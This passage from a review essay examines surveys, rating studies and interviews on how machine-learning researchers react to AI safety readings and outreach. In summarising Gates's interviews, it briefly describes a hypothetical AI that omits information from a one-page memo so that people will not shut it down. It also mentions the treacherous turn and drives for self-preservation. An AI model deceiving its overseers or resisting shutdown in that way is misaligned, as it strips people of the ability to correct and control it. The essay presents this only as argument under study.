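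The news may now matter more than any of these. Lightcone Infrastructure says that traffic to LessWrong jumped after the launch of ChatGPT and two pieces by Yudkowsky, one of them in *Time*, and that many measures of activity peaked in 2023. The surge was over by late 2024. More readers don't necessarily mean more researchers, but John Wentworth, going by occasional conversations with newcomers, said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one bleak essay by Yudkowsky. The 11 per cent for all of Yudkowsky's writing in the 2023 survey is a weak reason to doubt this, because most of those respondents had probably entered earlier.

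The Coefficient Giving grant-maker has the impression that, before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. If that is right, fewer of them arrive with the background that most of Bostrom's admirers seem to have had. The post includes no newer count to support this, and its author warns readers not to treat the 2023 figures as current. Any count would also lag behind, because people typically took two to four years to go from first hearing the ideas to coming to an adviser's attention, as Rose found in 2020. A machine-learning researcher who began worrying in 2025 might not be invited to a survey like this before 2027.

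## Tests of what machine-learning researchers think of safety readings

Open Philanthropy's surveys left out researchers who had tried the safety literature and lost interest. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) came closer to reaching them. Vael Gates, the former neuroscience student from the career interviews, and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, picked authors at random from the 2021 programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the field's main conferences. They asked every participant to rate the same eight introductions to AI safety, and about 28 people rated each one.

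### Eight introductions in three and a half hours

Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns set the order, and their suggested times add up to about three and a half hours. They kept the pieces fairly short. For example, participants watched the first 37 minutes of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, or read the transcript, and didn't have to read the long report it was based on.

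The table lists the items from best to worst on the three scores combined. The last column gives the order of the reading sessions. The first session covered Russell and Sam Bowman, who works on language models.

| Place | Item | Subject | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (opening posts) | How future AI systems may differ in kind from present ones | 2 |
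| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | What AI researchers think of the safety arguments | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | A case for safety work, for people who study language processing | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | Common misconceptions | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | The danger of giving a capable machine the wrong objective | 1 |
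| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* (talk) | An overview of research directions | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | How trained models could become misaligned | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | An in-depth argument that advanced AI is a serious risk | 3 |

Participants rated Steinhardt highest for liking, agreement and informativeness. Carlsmith came last for liking and informativeness, and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. But participants found Cotra's essay roughly as informative as Schulman's and Russell's, so they could evidently learn from a piece without much liking it or agreeing with it.

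In their written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk, and an emphasis on fear. Several asked for empirical evidence and for realism instead of speculation. Olah had made much the same complaint in 2016.

Effective altruists tend to like the three lowest-ranked items, and Gates and Burns thought all three were great. They concluded that what appeals to people in the movement may not work on machine-learning researchers. They had half expected this, partly because of Marius Hobbhahn's report on conversations with more than a hundred academics. They recommended writing more short technical primers, published papers that people could forward to colleagues, and collections of problems that a researcher could start on immediately. This amounted to asking for more agenda papers, although their test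 hadn't included any.

### How far to trust the ranking

Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, roughly how far an average from so few people tends to stray from the true one. A commenter divided the gap by its standard error and got 0.3 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06. If researchers in general liked the two pieces equally, a gap at least that large would still occur about 29 per cent of the time. Gates replied that this was no surprise. Gates had considered a fuller analysis of all three scores but couldn't settle how to do it, and published the averages.

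The reader's calculation treats the two averages as if they came from different people, but the same people rated both pieces. This makes the comparison more sensitive if those who liked one piece also tended to like the other. However, the gap would pass the usual test of significance only if the two sets of ratings had a correlation of at least about 0.73, which seems high for two such different pieces. First and second place are best treated as a tie. The gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is more believable because it appears on all three questions, although the same 28 or so people answered all of them.

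The fixed order is a bigger problem. Participants read the three lowest-ranked items in the middle, in sessions 3, 4 and 5. By then they had already read for an hour and faced an hour and a half of detailed argument about alignment. Carlsmith also came straight after Steinhardt, the favourite, and may have been rated lower because of the contrast. Gates and Burns could have addressed this by randomising the order for each participant. Because they didn't, nobody can tell whether participants disliked these pieces or disliked reading them one after another.

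Participants could also see who wrote each reading. Another commenter suggested putting well-known machine-learning researchers' names on Cotra's essay to see whether its scores rose, reasoning that people call an argument "speculative" when they don't respect the person making it. Gates agreed that status probably mattered a good deal but doubted there would be money or time for the experiment.

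The ranking doesn't simply follow reputation. Gates, who isn't a machine-learning researcher, came second. Christiano, Schulman and Steinhardt all co-wrote *Concrete Problems* but finished sixth, fourth and first. Gates's score calls for some caution because the participants rated the talk before being paid and knew that Gates was running the study. Gates thought this made little difference, since they seemed willing to criticise the talk in their comments.

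None of this tests the books directly. Russell's 2014 essay is the closest item to *Human Compatible* because it makes the book's central argument in a few pages. Carlsmith's talk is the closest to *Superintelligence* because it presents a philosopher's argument that capable machines would seek power and could cause an existential catastrophe. If the two pieces represent the books fairly, Russell's framing suits machine-learning researchers better than Bostrom's. But Turner and Casper chose to read all of *Superintelligence*, which is a very different experience from spending half an hour on Carlsmith's talk during a paid survey.

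None of the tested readings is a good substitute for *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt's posts begin with machine learning as practitioners know it, and Christiano's talk sets out research directions, but neither proposes a set of small experiments. One commenter wondered how *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a later agenda paper by Dan Hendrycks, Schulman, Steinhardt and a colleague, would have done. Judging by participants' complaints alone, it should have done well, but this is a guess. Participants who asked for evidence might have found a list of unsolved problems just as speculative.

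The scores also don't show whether anybody changed their mind or their work. Several readers said they would have preferred a question about how much each item had shifted the participants' views. Agreement in particular is a poor guide to what people will do next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which AI researchers were shown a summary of Russell's 2014 argument. Fifty-four per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

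### Whether a gentler case persuades people of less

Effective altruists and rationalists who read the results argued about them. One pointed out that some of the pieces participants liked most were less insistent about existential risk, while those by Cotra and Carlsmith, which were the most direct about it, did badly. This reader thought gentler introductions might persuade more people, but feared that those people would work on topics less relevant to a catastrophe. Another said that participants seemed to like safety arguments that leave out the safety concerns, so they presumably objected to the content and better presentation wouldn't help.

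Steinhardt's posts are the best example of this. As a third reader noted, he makes no explicit claim in them about existential risk and barely mentions alignment. Many machine-learning researchers would accept his main point anyway, that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. An article unrelated to AI risk might have won on the same three questions.

Gates's talk is the best counterexample. It deals with alignment and existential risk throughout, and it came second. But it reports Gates's interviews with about a hundred AI researchers, so viewers get data about their colleagues and hear their objections. This suggests that empirically minded researchers will listen to a talk about extinction if it looks like a study. One commenter predicted that the typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would leave Gates's talk knowing that alignment was a real subfield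 and perhaps looking out for good work in it. Gates replied that nobody had data on this and that other outcomes were just as easy to imagine.

Defenders of the gentle approach thought that researchers could work through the argument in stages. Somebody who starts with an uncontroversial point may think about it for some months and become more receptive to the stronger claim, or even reach it alone. One reader found this alarming because it sounded like choosing arguments for their persuasiveness instead of their truth. The defender replied that every step would have to be true, and that sceptics would be welcome to use the same method. Pointing people to a topic also leaves them freer to reject the conclusion than pushing them towards it all at once.

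One participant in the argument went much further and said there was too little time left to be strict about truth. Others rejected this on moral grounds, and also on the practical ground that people who can be persuaded by bad arguments are unlikely to do good alignment research.

Gates thought it mattered a good deal whether researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. Muehlhauser and Steinhardt had disagreed about nearly the same question in 2014. A popular introduction that omits the purpose of the work could lead many researchers to pursue the wrong problems if Muehlhauser was right that people who forget the purpose drift towards useless questions, but it would do little harm if Steinhardt was right that a well-chosen problem is enough. Ratings of essays can't settle this, so someone would have to compare what readers of each kind of introduction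 went on to publish.

Another objection was that the study's organisers seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The critic wrote that, from a quick look through the comments, many participants already knew the basic ideas and rejected them for reasons they hadn't fully spelled out, and that it was worth finding out why knowledgeable people disagreed. Gates pointed to the interviews, which covered that question. Someone else suggested that the two groups might want different things, since a researcher who cared mostly about their own interests could believe the risk was high and still sensibly work on AI.

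As the critic pointed out, a participant who calls Carlsmith's talk speculative may be describing it accurately, because it relies on arguments about systems that didn't exist at the time. Friendlier language wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

### Field's survey and its four excerpts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether a reading changes people's views. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

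Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field had based the statements on the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. One was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and another was that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each participant then received one of four short excerpts at random and rated the statements again.

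One excerpt was from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning largely about other technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner vividly describes rapid progress in the near future. For comparison, some participants got a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that did not discuss existential risk.

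Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for Field to rule out chance, and the four excerpts had similar effects. Aschenbrenner's scenario did no better than a magazine article that did not discuss the subject. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four. It had placed fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study, though it had easier competition here. One participant complained that their reading extrapolated a trend as Kurzweil's books do, and called this "bullshit thinking". Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

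Field took the small shifts as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them, but five minutes could equally have been too short to change their views. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each excerpt, so a modest advantage for Russell's essay would probably not have shown up. If individual answers typically moved by 0.7 of a point between the two ratings, the average shifts in two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.4 of a point to be statistically significant.

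### What the experts had heard of

Field also asked participants how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, 63 per cent for instrumental convergence, and 77 per cent for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Twenty-one per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives that figure as the share who had heard of it, which makes the ignorance look greater than it was.)

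The respondents had passed graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field, so it is striking that most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's two main theses, about ten years after his book. But 43 per cent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on the examples it has, though most of them had presumably done it many times. People can know an idea without knowing its name, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

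Participants who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Participants who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

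A few people may account for much of even this weak correlation. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they appear to come from seven people. These seven averaged 1.57 on the statement about overstated risk, compared with 3.27 for the academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and familiarity was unrelated to concern among everyone else, a typical spread of answers would still give a correlation of about −0.16 across the whole sample. Recalculating the correlation without the seven would show how much it depends on them.

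Seventy-seven per cent of Field's participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent said that people overstate the risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. It is easy to agree with a concern when a survey suggests it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not what concerned them.

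### Whether reading raises concern or concerned people read more

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, and that people who explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. Grace and colleagues also found that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates of them. But concern may instead lead people to read, since those who are already worried have more reason to continue past one essay than those who find the idea silly. Something else could also lead to both reading and concern. Emmons, for example, came to *Superintelligence* through an interest in doing good, but a survey like Field's would record only that he was concerned and knew the terms.

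Random assignment avoids this problem because the software chose each participant's reading regardless of their earlier worries. Field's experiment with four excerpts is therefore better evidence than the correlations, and it gives little support to the idea that reading raises concern. But a five-minute excerpt from Russell is too short to teach anyone what scalable oversight is, so the experiment hardly tests the claim that knowing such concepts makes people more concerned.

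A longer exposure did have an effect, on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard evening about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025). Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience had another 13. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

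Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who didn't, contrary to what Field's correlations suggest. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and half already put the risk at around 50 per cent or more. The results therefore can't show how familiarity relates to concern among researchers who wouldn't have attended.

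Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk. They also asked their questions right after the talk, when people may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker, even if they answer anonymously. It is unknown whether the newcomers were still more worried a month later.

Ten people in the audience described their knowledge of the arguments as expert. Eight gave the same answer after the event as before, two lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Kestin had asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and the two authors suggest that experts were better able to recognize the strength of that point. But only two experts changed their answers, so there is not much to explain. Nobody checked how much the ten knew or whether any of them had ever trained a model.

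## Interviews and conversations with researchers outside the field

Ratings and surveys record what researchers think of an argument, but seldom how they would reply to the person making it. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, heard many such replies as a student. By October 2022, he had talked about AI safety with somewhere between 100 and 200 academics, most of them PhD students. That figure, from *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), includes brief chats, long conversations, group meetings and invited talks.

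He was studying in Tübingen, Germany, where many of the conversations took place. He gave one introductory talk in his own lab and another to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. He and a colleague, Nikos Bosse, also presented a poster called "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" at two gatherings of PhD students, attended by about 150 and 200 people.

Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they were less likely to take him seriously when he began with existential risk. Some suspected that he wanted attention, or that he was using an enormous imagined disaster to make a tiny probability sound important. He sympathised, because he is sceptical of claims that fertiliser or nuclear power plants will wipe out humanity. He can't think of a detailed way for either to kill everyone, and his listeners had the same trouble with AI.

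He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as our inability to reliably look inside a neural network and see why it gives its answers. This problem matters more as networks become more powerful. Sometimes he asked people to think about how good GPT-3 was, how quickly such models were improving, and what could go wrong in ten years with one that nobody understood or could control. He admits this is simplistic, but it was usually enough to persuade people that somebody should work on the problem.

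A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn had mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than people, and asked whether that was alarmism. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did reach existential risk, but only after about half an hour on other things. He added that listeners responded better to hearing that extinction was plausible and experts were very unsure than to hearing that everyone was going to die. In the post itself he went a little further, writing that he found it easier not to mention existential risk unless somebody asked. Another commenter objected that leaving it out would prolong the confusion about the field. Hobbhahn often met people who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI.

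Hobbhahn's listeners also worried much more about people using AI to do harm, such as a government building a surveillance state, than about a system going wrong on its own. Many thought AI was just a tool that would do what its users wanted. A far larger group gave similar answers in mid-2024, when the UCL survey asked researchers an open question about their greatest worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,718 of the answers. About 11 per cent named malicious use and 10 per cent other misuse, compared with 4 per cent for alignment and control and 3 per cent for existential risk. Someone who takes extinction seriously could still name misuse when allowed only one worry, so the 3 per cent is a poor measure of how many would listen to Hobbhahn.

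### Papers, blog posts and academic careers

When listeners wanted to read more, Hobbhahn found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* especially useful to send. PhD students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even preprints that had not been peer reviewed, but not blog posts. Hobbhahn also had success with *AGI Safety from First Principles*, which Richard Ngo had published on the Alignment Forum, so online writing could work if it was careful enough.

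Few researchers credit *Concrete Problems* with bringing them into the field, but Hobbhahn's experience suggests it is useful as something to send a sceptical colleague without embarrassment. He didn't send people the same argument in both formats, so they may have responded well to the paper because it looked like a paper, or because it discusses ordinary machine-learning systems.

His listeners were cautious about changing topic largely because of their careers. A PhD student has to publish to get the degree and publish more to get a good postdoc position, ideally well-cited papers in prestigious venues. In 2022 few academics worked on AI safety, and others often regarded it as "not serious" or "too abstract". A student who switched could spend a year learning the subject and then write papers that reviewers rejected and colleagues didn't cite. Turner had faced much the same choice in 2018.

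Hobbhahn concluded that telling such a student to drop everything for alignment was unreasonable. He suggested safety work close to the student's own field instead. Someone in reinforcement learning could study reward design, or how to infer a reward function from behaviour, and someone who made neural networks more capable could study how they work internally. Mentioning established academics who worked on safety, such as Steinhardt, Hendrycks and Bowman, also helped a little.

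The drawback was that some people wanted credit for working on safety and relabeled their existing projects instead of changing them. Hobbhahn admits to having done this himself, thinks people rarely mean to deceive anyone, and recommends pointing it out kindly. Relabeling can be hard to identify, because a study of how classifiers handle unfamiliar images may well be useful for safety whatever its author calls it. But counting papers that mention safety would probably overestimate how many researchers have changed direction.

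Even people who agreed that the problem was very big, and knew how they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert them and instead explained why some people work on AI safety and offered a few ways to get involved. He thought this was more pleasant for listeners, who no longer felt that he was trying to sell them something. He still considered agreement worth having, because academics review papers, teach students and influence funding. He also knew of people who had entered the field because of a conversation with him, though he gives no number.

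Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research. PhD students could follow the technical arguments but had usually committed to a topic. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggested that their status depended on their current field, that they had less reason to listen to a student, and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, and some were intrigued. When a reader asked which senior people had listened, he said they seemed to be those who expected AI to transform the world soon.

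An academic who worked mainly with psychologists and biologists recognised almost everything in the post. However, this academic had found conservative colleagues quite responsive to existential risk, because they tend to see civilisation as fragile. Hobbhahn's advice on how to begin these conversations may therefore suit machine-learning researchers better than academics in general.

He returned to the post for LessWrong's retrospective review of writing from 2022. In the previous year he had talked to few academics but to more and more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who were much more receptive. Just hearing that companies were building something smarter than people without knowing how to control it was enough to frighten many of them. More of them acted on it than he had expected, though he guessed still fewer than one in ten. This opening is much closer to Bostrom's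 book than to a talk on interpretability. It is hard to say why it worked, because the audience had changed and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime.

### Vael Gates's 97 interviews

Vael Gates's interviews are much better documented. Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's page *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment and described a study of how researchers see AI and its future, without mentioning safety. Gates recalled that fewer than one in twenty of the people picked at random replied, and thought the low response rate favoured friendly people who had spare time or wanted the money. PhD students were the largest group, and the median age was about 30.

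Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, and when, if ever, it would be able to do every job people now do. Gates then described an AI that runs a company whose owner wants it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money, but nobody knows how to turn all of this into a formula that a machine can optimise. The researcher then said whether they agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

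The next step was a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If people have to approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them.

Seventy-six per cent of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41 per cent of AI alignment. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. The analysis usually counted anyone who had ever accepted an argument as accepting it, so 55 is a generous figure. The argument about being switched off drew a similar response. Of the 91 people who responded to it, 55 accepted it at some point and 51 rejected it at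 some point.

Thirty of the 55 who accepted the first argument had not heard of AI alignment. A few minutes of explanation was evidently enough to get many machine-learning researchers to accept a central point of both Bostrom's and Russell's books. Those who had already heard of the field were only a little more likely to agree.

Those who disagreed often expected engineers to solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI, or to catch them in testing before release. Others said that designers would choose a better objective, or that people also fail to do what others want and society still functions. Bostrom meant his "treacherous turn" argument to answer the point about testing.

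Seventeen people said misuse of AI was a bigger problem, as many of Hobbhahn's listeners had. Another obstacle was that very general AI seemed far off. Three-quarters of the researchers expected it eventually, but only about a third of those thought it might come within 50 years. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, says that believing it will happen at all is roughly a prerequisite for concern. A reader of Hobbhahn's post thought long timelines were perhaps the biggest obstacle for academics. In Field's later survey, 42 per cent agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

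### From agreement to new work

Gates asked 55 of the researchers, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, 3 were already doing it and 35 said no. The true rate of interest was probably lower than 13 in 55, because Gates tended to avoid annoying people who had rejected the arguments by not asking them the question. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. People who declined often had other priorities or thought it was somebody else's job. Some wanted examples of the danger in current systems.

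Agreeing with the argument didn't make people noticeably keener to work on alignment. Among the 50 who gave usable answers to both questions, 24 per cent of those who accepted the first argument were interested, compared with 31 per cent of those who didn't. Gates came to think that they had understood the question about interest as a practical one, about whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. Gates concluded that outreach should offer concrete problems related to a researcher's present work, and not just general philosophical ideas. Hobbhahn had reached nearly the same conclusion by talking to people beside a poster.

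Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new at work. That share is higher than Hobbhahn's guess of under one in ten, but a new action could be as small as mentioning the subject to a colleague.

None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview; they had either said no or given no answer. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and none of them reported doing anything new. This could be chance. Seven of the 28 people who had said no reported an action, and if those seven actions were spread at random over all 39 people, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none fell in the interested group. Still, polite interest at the end of an hour's conversation seems to be a poor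 guide to what a researcher will do.

### What the two accounts can support

Both Hobbhahn and Gates wanted researchers to take AI safety seriously, and their listeners knew it or could guess. A researcher talking to an enthusiastic student beside a poster may well soften a disagreement. Gates's project was also outreach, since its organisers wrote on the *AI Risk Discussions* website that they wanted people to be able to forward it to technical researchers.

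Hobbhahn offers general impressions, so readers have to trust his memory and judgement. They can check Gates's interviews, because 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts. The published counts deserve more caution, because one person did most of the tagging, knew whose transcript each one was, and had only some of the tags checked and corrected by Gates. A second reader might have put quite a few of the "yes, but" answers in another category.

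The two accounts seem to conflict about senior people. In Gates's data, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and have more influential publications, while age made little difference. But prestige differs from seniority, since a PhD student at a famous university is still junior. The correlation with university rank was about 0.37 among 67 people, and Gates examined a great many correlations without correcting for how many there were. Gates also interviewed only three full professors, so neither account provides much evidence about them.

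The interviews and conversations also can't show which opening works best. Gates presented the arguments to everyone in much the same order. Hobbhahn varied his approach, but over the years he also became more senior and more practised, and the models improved. He lists all of these as possible reasons the conversations got easier. The best support for his advice comes from the rating study, whose participants shared many of his listeners' dislikes.

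### Interviews and outreach since 2023

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered experienced machine-learning professionals a one-to-one call about safety research. Its staff discussed the reasons to work on catastrophic risk, then research close to the person's interests, and suggested opportunities or introductions. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 people, and 179 of the calls came from emails to authors at the main conferences.

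Arkose reported that 78 per cent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 per cent of participants gave feedback, so if the call did nothing for the rest, the figure for all participants would be about 41 per cent. Respondents answered straight after the call, and staff had chosen whom to email partly by who seemed likely to benefit. The acceleration could also have been modest. In an appeal for funds, Arkose called speeding up a professor's involvement by one to three months a great outcome. A reader asked whether it had tracked career changes or publications, which would be a much better test. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. Its staff guessed that funders may have feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off.

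By 2025 some researchers had become comfortable discussing Bostrom's more dramatic ideas. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and all but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from that automation. They mostly reached this idea by thinking about software they knew, and seventeen described coding assistants that gradually become able to do research on their own.

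However, these were not typical machine-learning researchers. Field and colleagues invited people who had written about self-improving systems or contributed to related workshops, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. A random sample like Gates's might have sounded much less worried.

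There is now also a paper on the subject of the kind Hobbhahn said academics respect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists among its co-authors Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. A student who raises the idea with a supervisor can now send a paper by people whose textbooks and papers the supervisor has probably read.

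Alarm has also become more common among people with technical standing. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This does not show that opinion has shifted since 2024, when 3 per cent named existential risk, because the earlier survey asked for a single greatest worry and the later one asked about a policy, which people can support for many reasons.

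More capable models have probably weakened the objection that powerful AI is too far off to matter. Speakers can also take the examples from current systems that some of Gates's interviewees said they needed from reported failures, many of which Yang, Yan and Wang catalogue. A speaker could probably now start with a recent incident and reach existential risk in less than Hobbhahn's half an hour, but this is a guess, because none of these interviews and surveys compared one opening with another. The case for starting with extinction rests mostly on audiences like the one Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard, who had chosen to hear about it.

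Career incentives may have changed more slowly. jeybird248, in *Reflection*, describes attending NeurIPS 2025 as an undergraduate who had already published a first-author paper. People lost interest as they learned the student's university, supervisor and topic, and it "did not help" that the topic was AI safety when most of the conference was excited about reinforcement learning. An undergraduate from a less famous lab might have had a similar reception with any topic.

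## Readers whom the books left unconvinced, or who later rejected their arguments

People who read a book about AI risk and carry on with their jobs seldom write about it. Ada, a data scientist in Finland, wrote a long account in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She had a master's degree in computer science, specialising in algorithms and machine learning, and had worked as an AI developer since 2018. She also helped run an effective altruism group in which many of her friends took AI risk very seriously, so she had good reasons to want the books to convince her.

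She first borrowed *Superintelligence* in 2019, on a philosophy student's recommendation, and soon gave up because it bored her. For the next two years she avoided the question. At first she told people that she didn't know enough to have an opinion, and later that she wasn't talented enough for safety work. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode seemed to confirm this, since she took it to mean that she would need a PhD from a particular group at a top university. Another computer science student understood the same part of the episode to mean that motivated people didn't need a PhD.

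She also suspected that her colleagues and her friends meant different things by "AI". The AI she built at work needed suitable training data and a way to connect to other software, while the AI her friends discussed seemed to need only enough computing power. She had no way of telling what such a machine could do, so she left the subject to people who sounded more confident.

### What the two books settled for her

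In 2021 Ada finished *Superintelligence* and came away taking AI risk "way less seriously". Its stranger passages made it hard for her to trust the more sensible ones. For example, Bostrom considers giving a machine the values that superintelligences built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse would probably have. She understood this to require simulating all of physics, which didn't sound practical to her. A reader replied that Bostrom probably meant reasoning about hypothetical cases, not running a simulation. Ada did think Bostrom explained well why the first solutions people think of are difficult to carry out.

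She read *Human Compatible* next and liked it far more. Russell discussed present systems such as recommendation engines, avoided enormous numbers, and wrote equations she recognised as mathematics. She no longer thought AI safety was "some random nonsense", but it still seemed very far from relevant to any method she knew.

Her university's popular AI course teaches a common objection, that a machine clever enough to defeat people would also realise that nobody wants the whole planet turned into a paper clip factory. She had once been unsure about this argument, but after reading the books and many blog posts and taking an online course, she could explain why it was a bad one. She still couldn't connect the models she trained with the machines in the books. She didn't know which limits of present systems would still apply, where people got their probabilities of catastrophe, or why they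 believed safe AI was possible.

A friend of hers, an algorithms researcher with no ties to effective altruism, also read both books. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" and thought Russell was "clearly not a madman". But he couldn't see why Russell was worried when the machine-learning professor at their own university wasn't, and he decided to stay out of the subject. He gave Russell a fair hearing because of Russell's standing in the field, but he also weighed the view of an expert he knew.

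The designer of the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals told Ada that neither Bostrom's book nor Russell's was very persuasive. The designer thought that Bostrom says too little about machine learning to support such large claims, and that Russell spends only a couple of pages on the core of the problem. The designer also thought that Russell's assistance games did less than 5 per cent of the conceptual work of solving alignment. Another commenter who worked on alignment defended assistance games. This commenter gave about even odds that the main technical objection would prove fatal, but said the approach would obviously be worth pursuing if that were the only objection.

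### Three people who named *Superintelligence*

While taking the course, Ada looked for participants who had worked with machine learning before they became interested in safety, and asked what had convinced them. Three replied. They had first heard of AI safety through 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. This surprised her, and she began to think it might be a good first book after all.

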